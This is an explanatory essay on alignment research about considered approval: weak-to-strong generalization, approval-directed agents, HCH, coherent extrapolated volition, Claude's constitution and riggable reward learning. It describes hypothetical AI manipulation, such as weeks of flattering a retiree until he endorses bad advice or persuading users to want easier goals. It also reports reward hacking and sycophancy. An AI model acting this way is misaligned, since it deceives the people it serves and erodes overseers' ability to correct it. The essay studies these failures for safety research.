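A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels scores 1.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students, from the GPT-4 family, often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of it to over 40%, depending on how strong the supervisor was. They did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap, although this is the task closest to RLHF.

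That task is also limited evidence about reflection, because the labels counted as correct are ordinary human preferences, of the kind developers use to train reward models. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict which responses people choose from a small model's poor guesses, but it would still reproduce any systematic errors in those choices.

The researchers can compute something close to a conflict score from this experiment because they know where the supervisor was wrong. When a task has two possible answers, a student who disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be correct. So if a student agrees with its supervisor more often than it is correct, it must have copied more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In the invented example with 1,000 pairs, both models are correct 85% of the time, but one agrees with the quick raters 95% of the time and the other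 87%.

Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high with ordinary training. They mention it dropping below the student's own accuracy in only a few cases, all with an added technique that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. This suggests that students given ordinary training usually copied about half or more of their supervisors' mistakes, even while outperforming the supervisors.

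Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but students tended to copy more of them as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The increase in copying fits the calculation in bits, where a mistake becomes worth learning once enough examples of it have accumulated.

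### Which mistakes a student copies

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues flipped some correct labels to create several sets with the same number of errors. When they flipped labels at random, the student largely did not reproduce the errors and became much more accurate than its labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest examples, the student quickly learned to make the same mistake. In another experiment, the supervisor used some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. That student barely improved on its supervisor.

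They also tried to make the mistakes as easy to copy as possible by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every question. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The technique that rewards confidence recovered 0.046, down from about 0.8 on the original tasks.

This result matters most for human ratings. A student model has little reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong, but it was trained on a great deal of text about how people go wrong, including what flatters them and which arguments they fall for. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so their experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. Human raters' preference for long or confident answers is much more like the flipped labels on long examples than like random noise.

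Later theory explains the same pattern. As *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts, a framework from 2024 shows that a student can beat its supervisor when it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a related bound:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon) .$$

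Misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the labels it trained on, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small under favorable conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.06, and the remainder is 0.01, then the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that fits its labels perfectly has no misfit, so the bound guarantees no improvement.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three reasons from earlier work why a student might not fit its supervisor's mistakes: the student has more capacity, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it absorbs the mistakes. The paper then describes another mechanism, in linear regression, by which a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor can outperform it even when training runs to completion. This makes it seem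 less likely that students correct mistakes only because training stops early, though the result may not carry over from linear regression to a chatbot that can model its raters.

The student's existing knowledge also matters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75%. They suggest that the two have different knowledge. To test this, they measured how similar the models in each of 12 pairs were before training them on 15 tasks. The gains depended on both the models' accuracy and how well their knowledge complemented each other. A language model and a retiree presumably complement each other well, since the model has learned survival tables and the retiree knows what he wants.

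*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that ranking supervisors by raw accuracy can be arbitrarily far from the best choice, because a supervisor's errors do harm only to the extent that the student learns them. Suppose one group of raters is wrong about 20% of the answers, at random, and another is wrong about only 10%, always because they prefer the longer answer. The second group is more accurate, but the student will probably learn its preference for length, while it can average out the first group's random errors. A developer who wants considered approval might therefore do better with the first group.

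### Overruling the labels

Developers can try to keep the student from copying mistakes in its labels by rewarding confident predictions. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this technique raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its labels is correct. The student learns from the labels that the predictor rates as likely to be correct, and can then supervise the next student. Simpler measures of confidence often accept a supervisor's confident mistakes and reject its hesitant correct answers, according to the paper. Activations aren't available for human raters, so this method would need another sign that a rating is unreliable. Response time isn't an obvious candidate, because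 people in the kidney study who took longer gave less stable answers.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weaker model limits a student model to the weaker model's level. It instead takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the student. A similar method for ratings would learn how people's judgments change between a quick look and an evening's thought, then apply the same change to new quick ratings. That could work, but only for developers who have already collected some considered ratings to compare.

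The largest gains so far came from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment used data on which chat answers people prefer, with a student of 4 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude copies recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

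Several of their methods discount suspicious labels. One finds, without using any labels, a pattern inside the student that seems to track the right answer. It then gives very little weight to examples where the supervisor's label disagrees with this pattern. This method recovered 93% of the gap. Another estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the student's own prediction, which recovered 78%.

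These results show that a student model can contain the knowledge needed to correct its supervisor, even on preference data. They are weaker evidence of what a model learns from ratings by default, because the methods deliberately favor the student's own predictions and standard RLHF does not. The AI researchers could also submit unlimited attempts and see each one's score against the correct labels. In a test of considered approval, this would mean using the considered ratings, which are supposed to stay hidden, to choose the training method.

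The methods have also worked less well outside the setting where the AI researchers found them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the one that estimates label errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people found helpful. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The starting model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out what the model knew, because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers and never let it reason first.

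Even a method that worked at that scale would have to distinguish a rater's mistakes from his unusual preferences. If the retiree cares much more than most people about leaving money to his children, his ratings will differ from what a model predicts a sensible person would want. A method that discounts surprising labels would treat those ratings as mistakes and steer him toward the annuity, which he would still reject after thinking it over.

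## Proposals to build AI around an idealized rater

Developers could try to design a model to aim at considered approval, rather than hope that it learns this aim from ratings. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worked on AI alignment years before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings, proposed several ways to do this. Their proposals differ in whose judgment counts, how that person or group gets to think, and what they judge.

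### Hugh and Arthur

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano illustrates his approval-directed agent with an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. *Abstract approval-direction* puts the agent's rule in symbols. Arthur picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$V(a) = \text{how good Hugh would consider } a \text{ to be, upon reflection}.$$

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts what he would say. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs with little effort, and the hypothetical Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can spend days on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

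An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits Arthur's decisions. A chess-playing Arthur would pass over a brilliant move if Hugh still couldn't see the point after long thought, just as a model that aims at the retiree's considered approval passes over the annuity. Christiano would get around this by having Hugh judge smaller steps. Hugh may be unable to judge the brilliant move but able to judge which line of play is worth examining next, and many such judgments could add up to much better chess than Hugh plays.

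In return, Hugh keeps control. Suppose he has firmly told Arthur to switch off, but Arthur estimates that it could serve him better by staying on. Arthur will still switch off if Hugh would rate that more highly. If the designers gave Arthur a poor theory of how to make decisions, Hugh can also disapprove of the results, whereas an AI with a fixed wrong goal might never correct the mistake on its own. Christiano would start with a simple Arthur and an ordinary Hugh and improve both in parallel, with Arthur advising on how to define a better overseer. This works only if the early overseers approve of such changes and can tell which are improvements.

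### One person and an unlimited computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by describing how to find out. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives an extreme version. It starts from a mathematical model of one person's brain, fitted to brain scans, and places this person in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited speed and memory. He can make the place comfortable, add copies of himself or other people for company, and simulate whatever he likes until he has made up his mind. The process then outputs a single number, and the real AI acts to make that number as high as possible. The person can make the number depend on what the AI does, for example to reward it for replacing itself with a better kind of AI.

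Nobody could run this process, but the AI would only have to reason about its outcome. In much the same way, we can guess without simulating the person's thoughts that he would end up opposing torture.

In the comments on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that introduced the idea to the forum LessWrong, one objector imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the scans. The definition would still pick out the same person, because its unlimited computer could try every possible scan until one matched. We would still know that he opposes torture, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition alone. The reply was that an AI could use what people already know about each other, or ask them. That seems reasonable for an AI that can talk to people, though it must then recognize that the people it asks resemble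 the person in the definition.

Other objections concerned the person himself. After ten years shut away with one moral question, he might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could build himself a pleasant environment. The person might also conclude that he ought to be selfish, and have the AI look after his simulated self instead of the people outside. Christiano's worry that a thought experiment might change someone's priorities applies here too, since anyone given an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that he was in a thought experiment.

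Christiano didn't think the proposal was an adequate solution, and he wrote that you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. But he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Because the goal is precise, critics can say exactly which step would go wrong.

### A person consulting copies

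A person given unlimited time to think may change beyond recognition. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", instead divides the thinking among many copies of the person. In Christiano's example from *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a person named Hugh has a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if he had the same machine. The imitated Hugh can consult another imitated Hugh, and so on. Christiano considered HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but admitted it had plenty of problems.

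If the retiree took Hugh's place, he might ask one copy how long he is likely to live, another what annuities pay, and a third how his wife would manage if he died first. The first copy could ask further copies about survival tables and about the illness that killed his father. Suppose each copy works for two hours and asks three questions, and the tree has ten levels. It then contains

$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^9 = 29{,}524$$

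copies, who together do about thirty working years of thinking, although none of them works past lunchtime. But they all share his conviction that the men in his family die at seventy. A copy may report that he has a good chance of reaching ninety-five, and the retiree at the top may read this and not believe it.

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay by Christiano on a website that hosts many alignment writings, gives a closely related definition. Let $J$ be a function that answers any question, and let $R^J$ be the answers a person would give after a few days on each question with $J$ to consult. The function $J$ counts as his considered judgment if

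$$J = R^J .$$

In other words, another round of the same kind of reflection would leave every answer unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such $J$ exists, provided its answers can be partly random.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that there may be many, some of them weird. For example, suppose the retiree handles the annuity question by putting the same question to $J$ and copying the answer. Either yes or no then satisfies the equation, without his having thought about annuities at all. Christiano also considers a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to repeat it, whatever the question. He hopes people could catch such answers by scrutinizing each step closely. A stricter remedy is to allow only questions that lead, after finitely many steps, to ones a person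 can answer unaided.

The arrangement could let a person who is no good at chess judge any position perfectly. White wins from a given position if at least one of his moves leads to a position that he also wins, so the person only has to ask $J$ about each move in turn. A four-year-old couldn't use this method, and his considered judgment about political economy would be no better than his first reaction. Christiano hopes that adults are past some threshold, because they know to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it, but a cleverer species might see adults the way we see the four-year-old.

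### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes all of humankind the rater. His AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. He imagines a man, Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

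He names three things that can make such an extrapolation unreliable. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how far they contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is today. He also suggests that an AI should need more agreement to push the future in a specific direction than to prevent something. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is not a strong reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A similar rule would let the retiree's various reflecting selves reject the cheerful yes without letting any one of them impose the annuity.

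While writing, Yudkowsky came to regard these rules as something people might choose later instead of a fixed part of the design. He calls coherent extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant mainly to find out what process people would rather have. The programmers would not need to get it exactly right the first time. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, with the AI shutting down or calling a programmer instead of guessing.

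These proposals all assume that an AI can tell whether a change in someone's values is growth or corruption. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a related theory of what "right" means, in which people get time to consider more arguments only if the arguments aren't "hacking my brain". Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists shows how hard it is to say which arguments do that.

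The table compares the four proposals with considered approval as a learned target.

| | Who judges | How they reflect | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | A chosen overseer | Hypothetically, at length, with whatever help the designers specify | One action |
| Indirect normativity (2012) | One simulated person | With an unlimited computer, for as long as he likes | Everything the AI brings about |
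| HCH | One person and imitations of him | In short stretches, each consulting further copies | One question |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humankind | As wiser people who grew up further together | What kind of process should shape the future |
| Learned considered approval | Whoever the model has come to represent as its rater | In whatever way the model has come to represent | Usually one answer, perhaps a long task |

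### Two boxes and a diamond

Christiano's example of the diamond in one of two boxes also appears in Yudkowsky's essay, with a different lesson. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the helper knows that it is in box B. Handing over box A wouldn't help Fred, since he asked for it only because he guessed wrong. Yudkowsky's lesson is that the helper should go by what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was.

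In Christiano's version, the AI doesn't know which box holds the diamond either. Suppose its evidence makes box A 70% likely. If the rater would eventually learn the truth and give 1 to the right box and 0 to the wrong one, the AI expects a rating of 0.7 for box A and 0.3 for box B, so it takes A. A rater who only ever saw the AI's evidence would also prefer A. Both raters lead to the same action, so designers may as well specify the less informed one, who is much easier to define.

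The two lessons lead to different actions when the AI knows more than the rater. Suppose the AI has looked inside box B and seen the diamond, but can't show the modest rater anything that would convince him. He still prefers box A, so an approval-directed agent gives him box A, which is empty.

A design that judges whole futures would need a far wiser rater. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world $w$ as

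$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}.$$

Christiano thinks the reflection in this formula would probably include learning more than humanity knows now and settling every open question about what kind of society we want. The retiree, by contrast, only has to think about his own old age to rate the annuity advice.

Christiano sees a large practical advantage in the modest kind of reflection because people can carry it out and developers can train on the recorded results, whereas nobody can record what humankind would want if it had grown up further together. But training on recorded judgments brings back the uncertainty about what a model learns, and the definition of $V(a)$ does not remove that uncertainty.

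### Approval for the steps in between

If Arthur searches for the actions that Hugh rates highest, some of them will be actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. Suppose the retiree would give 0.95 to a reply containing a chart with a misleading scale, because he wouldn't notice the problem even after an evening's thought. An agent that maximizes his considered approval would use the chart.

Christiano answers by applying the rule to Arthur's internal decisions as well. Arthur then performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, not because it will raise the final rating. If the retiree considered the step of looking for charts he will misread, he would give it a very low rating. The agent therefore doesn't take that step, so it has no procedure for finding his blind spots. In Christiano's phrase, a rating obtained through the rater's error is not approval "for approved reasons".

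An AI can't choose every step by checking whether Hugh would approve, because the checking itself takes steps. For example, a program moves data between registers because that is the next instruction. Christiano accepts that the lowest levels will be ordinary code and simple rules of thumb, which programmers choose because they tend to lead to approved behavior. Most steps in a goal-directed system don't involve consulting the goal either.

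The argument works better against deliberate exploitation than against accidents. The retiree might approve a step such as "make ten versions of the chart and keep the one that seems clearest". If misleading scales make charts seem clearer, the agent will end up with a misleading chart even though he approved every step. To prevent this, he would have to understand what each step tends to select for, which can be harder than judging the finished reply.

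RLHF doesn't offer the same protection, because it mostly scores outputs and strengthens whatever internal steps produced the high-scoring ones. In the same essay, Christiano discussed a similar case, in which designers search through possible agents and keep those that behave well. The designers have no control over the agents' internal behavior, and an agent that maximized approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

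### The crater

No specification will be exactly right, so it matters a lot what happens when one is slightly wrong. Christiano is fairly relaxed about this in *Approval directed agents*. He writes that if Hugh, the human overseer, felt apathetic and would judge actions only superficially, Arthur, the AI, would act half-heartedly instead of energetically pursuing the wrong thing. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem.

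In a post on Arbital, he extends this claim to three kinds of system that follow a user's short-term preferences: approval-directed agents, systems that imitate what the user would tell them to do, and systems that infer what the user would like them to do next. He pictures the correct interpretation of those preferences as surrounded by a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. Anywhere in the crater, the AI asks the user what to do and doesn't manipulate them, so the user can correct it, and every starting point eventually leads to the same place. Designers only have to start somewhere in the crater, and even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them.

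In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky explains why near misses in other designs worried him. Suppose people have hundreds of separate drives and a programmer gives an AI rough copies of ten of them. The AI will override everything the other drives protect, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. Yudkowsky's own proposal is meant to avoid this, because nobody has to list the drives in advance. A user who cares about his liberty will disapprove of losing it, even if no designer thought of liberty.

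According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could mispredict what its user would approve of. The AI might learn that the user generally takes and approves actions that maximize expected utility, and adopt that as its rule for predicting him, but with a measure of utility slightly different from his. The rule would predict him well in ordinary situations, but it might also predict that he would approve of an irreversible action that scored extremely well on the AI's measure, even one that killed him.

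Christiano was not impressed. He considered this a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve, so the dispute is about how hard it would be for an AI to notice that the prediction is bad or at least doubtful. He conceded that this may look easy to us because we are humans predicting humans, but he still thought it was easy to predict that people won't generally endorse their own deaths. Language models have since made his position look stronger. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, and current ones don't need a theory of utility to predict that their users would rather stay alive.

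Smaller errors in a model's goal are harder to dismiss. Quick approval agrees with considered approval on most questions, so the two goals look close by ordinary measures, yet a model that aims at quick approval has a reason to flatter and mislead. Such a model may not correct itself toward considered approval, or may do so only with other people's help. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI withdrew it within days, although many of the ratings that had helped produce the problem were favorable.

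Ryan Carey, commenting on the post, questioned the crater for a different reason. He agreed that actions near the good-enough ones might also be good if the AI picked among the kinds of action that people take, but thought that an AI that *optimizes* would still find extreme cases that nobody had foreseen. Suppose an AI predicts Hugh's approval correctly except for one possible action in a million, which would appall him but which the AI scores at 0.99. If it picks at random from ordinary actions, it will take an appalling one about once in a million choices. If it searches ten million actions for the highest score, it should find about ten appalling ones, and it will prefer them to the best decent action, which scores 0.9.

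Carey mentions a compromise called quantilizing, in which an AI picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth of ordinary actions. If one in a million ordinary actions is appalling, the AI would take an appalling one at most once in 100,000 choices, but it would also miss most of the very best actions. The drift penalty in RLHF involves the same trade-off.

### Mistaking means for ends

A small error can also lead to the worst possible result without any unusual action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She might make this choice because she enjoys vegetables, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

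They then analyze a world with only three states. An agent starts in a common state worth 0 per step. Whenever it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches a middle state, which costs 1 point. From there it can move on to the goal, worth a large reward $M$, after which it lands back in the common state. It can also stay in the middle state, paying 1 point per step forever. A full round trip takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$, so the long-run average is

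$$\frac{M - 1}{1/\epsilon + 2} .$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.97 per step, compared with −1 for staying in the middle.

Now suppose the person gives the middle state a little credit for being on the way to the goal, say 5 points instead of −1. A round trip then earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes these mistaken scores therefore stays in the middle and never reaches the goal, which is the worst possible result under the true scores.

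Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value, where a state's value is the long-run reward it leads to:

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_* ,$$

up to rescaling. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ is slightly more than 2%. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

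Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps and choose partly by where each step leads. They show that if a standard method assumes these choices reflect only immediate reward, then with unlimited data it learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Reflection makes a rater look further ahead, so his choices depend more on value and are more liable to be misread in this way.

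An approval-directed agent should avoid this trap. In the middle state, it compares only the actions available to it and picks the one Hugh would prefer. Hugh would prefer that it move on, since staying is about 2 points worse by the true scores. The trap affects agents that add up scores over time. When RLHF gives one score to one reply, there is little to add up, but an agent that collects approval at every stage of a long task has an incentive to prolong the approved stages.

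Scoring each action by how much worse it is than the best one available would also avoid the trap in principle, because an agent's total score could never exceed zero. But Marklund and colleagues note that agents in earlier experiments by Knox and colleagues still did badly in several environments when the learned scores only approximated this measure.

The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where an agent can reach the rewarding states only rarely but can easily linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. They cite an agent that learned to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung, collecting credit for being nearly finished. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions such as constant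 handwashing. It earns credit whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute but nothing more once the patient is cured, so it keeps asking for one more minute.

Christiano's claim about the crater is compatible with the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of agents. Christiano's agents choose each action by how much approval that action would get, and a person can correct them. Marklund and colleagues study agents that maximize a fixed score forever. A chatbot that answers one question is closer to the agents Christiano describes. An AI agent that works on a task for days, and is trained with rewards for its total score, may be closer to those that Marklund and colleagues study.

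### What a learned target lacks

Each of the four proposals specifies who the rater is. When a model instead learns from human feedback to aim at considered approval, nobody has written down which rater it should use. It may represent the rater as the person asking, an average of the contractors who rated its answers, or the kind of expert the developers would have liked to hire, and it may use different raters on different subjects. The retiree would get different advice about leaving money to his children depending on which rater the model used.

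The reflection procedure is equally hard to find in a trained model. If Arthur works from a written question that gives Hugh "a few hours", the designers can read it and rule out other procedures, such as a month on an internet forum. A trained model has no such question to inspect, so developers have to estimate the procedure from the model's behavior, by checking whether its advice matches what people conclude after an evening alone or after an evening with a doctor.

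A written specification is also easier to correct than a learned target. If "a few hours" is too short, the designers can change it to "a week", and if Hugh proves a poor judge, they can name someone else. With a learned target, they can change the ratings or the instructions and retrain, but they can't be sure that the new training has replaced the old rater instead of adding an exception for the cases it covered.

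These advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. Christiano calls the definition of "reflection" a tricky philosophical problem, and even "the user" needs a definition that a machine can apply. He would prefer to solve both problems by training on examples of people's reflective judgments. The designers would then know who supplied the examples, but not necessarily what rater the model had learned. Indirect normativity specifies its rater most exactly, but its author wouldn't want anyone to run it.

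A learned target may even have an advantage over one that designers specify. The idea of reflection that a language model learns in pretraining probably already excludes spending a month among the fund's admirers, whereas designers would need an explicit rule to exclude it. But the model's idea of reflection would be hard to check, and hard to fix if it were wrong.

### A written constitution for a trained model

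Developers can combine the two approaches by describing the values they want in ordinary language and training a model to have them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does this for Anthropic's models. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, also wrote the essay about galaxy Joe. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave.

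Askell and colleagues distinguish helpfulness from pleasing the user. They ask Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. The retiree's immediate desire is a yes or no about the fund. His final goals are probably an income that lasts and something for his children, which is roughly what he would care about after thinking it over. Concern for his wellbeing, which the constitution connects with long-term flourishing, goes further and gives Claude a reason to bring up the annuity even if he will never like the idea. His autonomy limits what Claude may do about it. In the constitution's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, and Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

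The constitution therefore combines something like considered approval with concern for goodness and respect for the person's own decisions, and it mostly relies on Claude's judgment to balance them. This is much less exact than $V(a)$, but it doesn't depend entirely on one rater's verdict. If the reply the retiree would approve of on reflection differs from the one that would be best for his wellbeing, Claude can explain the annuity honestly and leave the choice to him.

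Askell and colleagues deal with correction separately. They want Claude, during the current period of AI development, to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. One reason they give is that training is imperfect and could leave a version of Claude with harmful values or mistaken views that people would need to find and fix. They also expect parts of the constitution to look misguided later and plan to revise it.

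Anyone can read the constitution and propose a change to it, as with Hugh's written instructions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always follow the constitution, so Anthropic still has to test what the model does when the retiree is in a hurry and obviously hoping for a yes.

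## What changes when the model can influence the reflection

So far the retiree has done his thinking alone or with other people, and the model has only had to predict what he would conclude. A model that talks to him every day can also influence his conclusions. It can choose which facts he hears first and change how he feels about the adviser who brings them. Such a model can win his considered approval by changing him until he approves of its advice, as well as by giving advice he would have approved of anyway.

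### A fourth reply

Suppose that when he asks about the fund, the model puts off answering and starts to build trust. It writes to him every morning for weeks, admiring his judgment, asking after his health, and sometimes mentioning that his daughter seems very interested in his will. By the end he endorses whatever the model says, and he would still endorse it after an evening's thought. The model then tells him to leave everything in the one fund and stop opening the statements.

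| Reply | Quick approval | Approval by present standards | Approval by resulting standards | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Balanced comparison | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Annuity advice | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Weeks of trust-building | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Present standards are the ones he holds before the model influences them, and resulting standards are the ones he holds afterwards. The first three replies don't change his standards, so each has the same considered score in both columns.

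A model that aims at approval by the resulting standards chooses the trust-building, which has a goodness of 0.05. A model that aims at quick approval would have given him the cheerful yes, which has a goodness of 0.2. So considered approval can be a worse target than quick approval if the model is free to influence the person who is reflecting.

### Three readings of the target

Let $x$ be a plan, meaning everything the model will say and do, including any effect on the retiree. Let $A_\theta(x)$ be the approval he would give the plan if he had a full account of it, an evening to think, and the standards $\theta$. His present standards are $\theta_0$, and the plan leaves him with the standards $\theta_x$. If the model stayed out of it and he went through some reflection procedure $P$, he would arrive at $\theta_P$. "What he would approve of on reflection" could then mean any of these:

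$$V_{\text{without}}(x) = A_{\theta_P}(x), \qquad V_{\text{present}}(x) = A_{\theta_0}(x), \qquad V_{\text{resulting}}(x) = A_{\theta_x}(x).$$

Only in the formula for resulting standards does the plan also appear in the subscript. There, when the model chooses a plan, it also chooses the judge. We can separate the two effects by writing

$$A_{\theta_x}(x) = A_{\theta_0}(x) + \left[A_{\theta_x}(x) - A_{\theta_0}(x)\right].$$

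The bracketed term is the model's gain from changing the rater. For the trust-building reply, it is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is nearly the whole score. For the other replies, it is zero. The other two formulas have no such term because the model cannot alter $\theta_0$ or $\theta_P$.

If $P$ is a single evening alone, it probably doesn't change the retiree's standards, so reflection without the model also gives the trust-building a value of 0.1. With longer reflection, the two formulas could give different values. After a year of reading and talking to friends, he might care less about leaving money to his children. A model that aims at $V_{\text{without}}$ would take that into account, unlike one that aims at $V_{\text{present}}$.

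Both of these formulas allow the model to change him. He may want to worry less about money and approve in advance of an adviser who helps him do so, in which case the model changes him because he wants to change. Under resulting standards, the model has a reason to change him whether or not he wants it to.

A developer can't tell from ratings of single replies which formula a model has learned. Short replies rarely change anyone's standards, and the formulas give the same results as long as those standards don't change. The results differ once a model has a memory and weeks to work.

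### Steering the answer to "what do you want?"

The trouble is easiest to calculate when the model is unsure what the person wants. Suppose the retiree wants either fast growth or an income that lasts as long as he does, and the adviser thinks these are equally likely. Growth is easy to deliver and earns the adviser 10 points, while a lasting income is harder and earns 3. If the adviser asks honestly and pursues whatever he answers, it expects

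$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 3 = 6.5 .$$

If it first talks him into wanting growth, and this works 95% of the time whatever he wanted before, it expects

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 3 = 9.65 .$$

The adviser has gained 3.15 points without getting better at anything. Persuasion would raise its score even if it worked only slightly more than half the time. But persuasion serves the person being advised poorly by the standards he had before the conversation. If pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing to him, the persuader delivers only $0.5 \times 0.95 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 3$, or about 4.8.

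Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out a general theory of this problem for agents that learn their goal and pursue it at the same time. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can push the expected outcome of the learning in one direction. To be unriggable, the process has to satisfy the condition that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e(h) \mid \pi\right] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi ,$$

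where $h$ is the history of what the agent did and saw, and $e(h)$ is the average of the possible goals, weighted by how probable each one is after that history. The adviser's process fails, because honest asking weights growth and income equally while persuasion weights them 95 to 5.

They also define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but can't alter. With $\mu$ for a way the world might be and $R$ for a goal, the agent's beliefs about its goal must then take the form

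$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h) .$$

The history tells the agent which world it is in, and the world determines the goal.

The running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent tells her. If her parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If she knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent is instead equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable. But she can still influence it, because her choice of parent decides the answer when the parents disagree.

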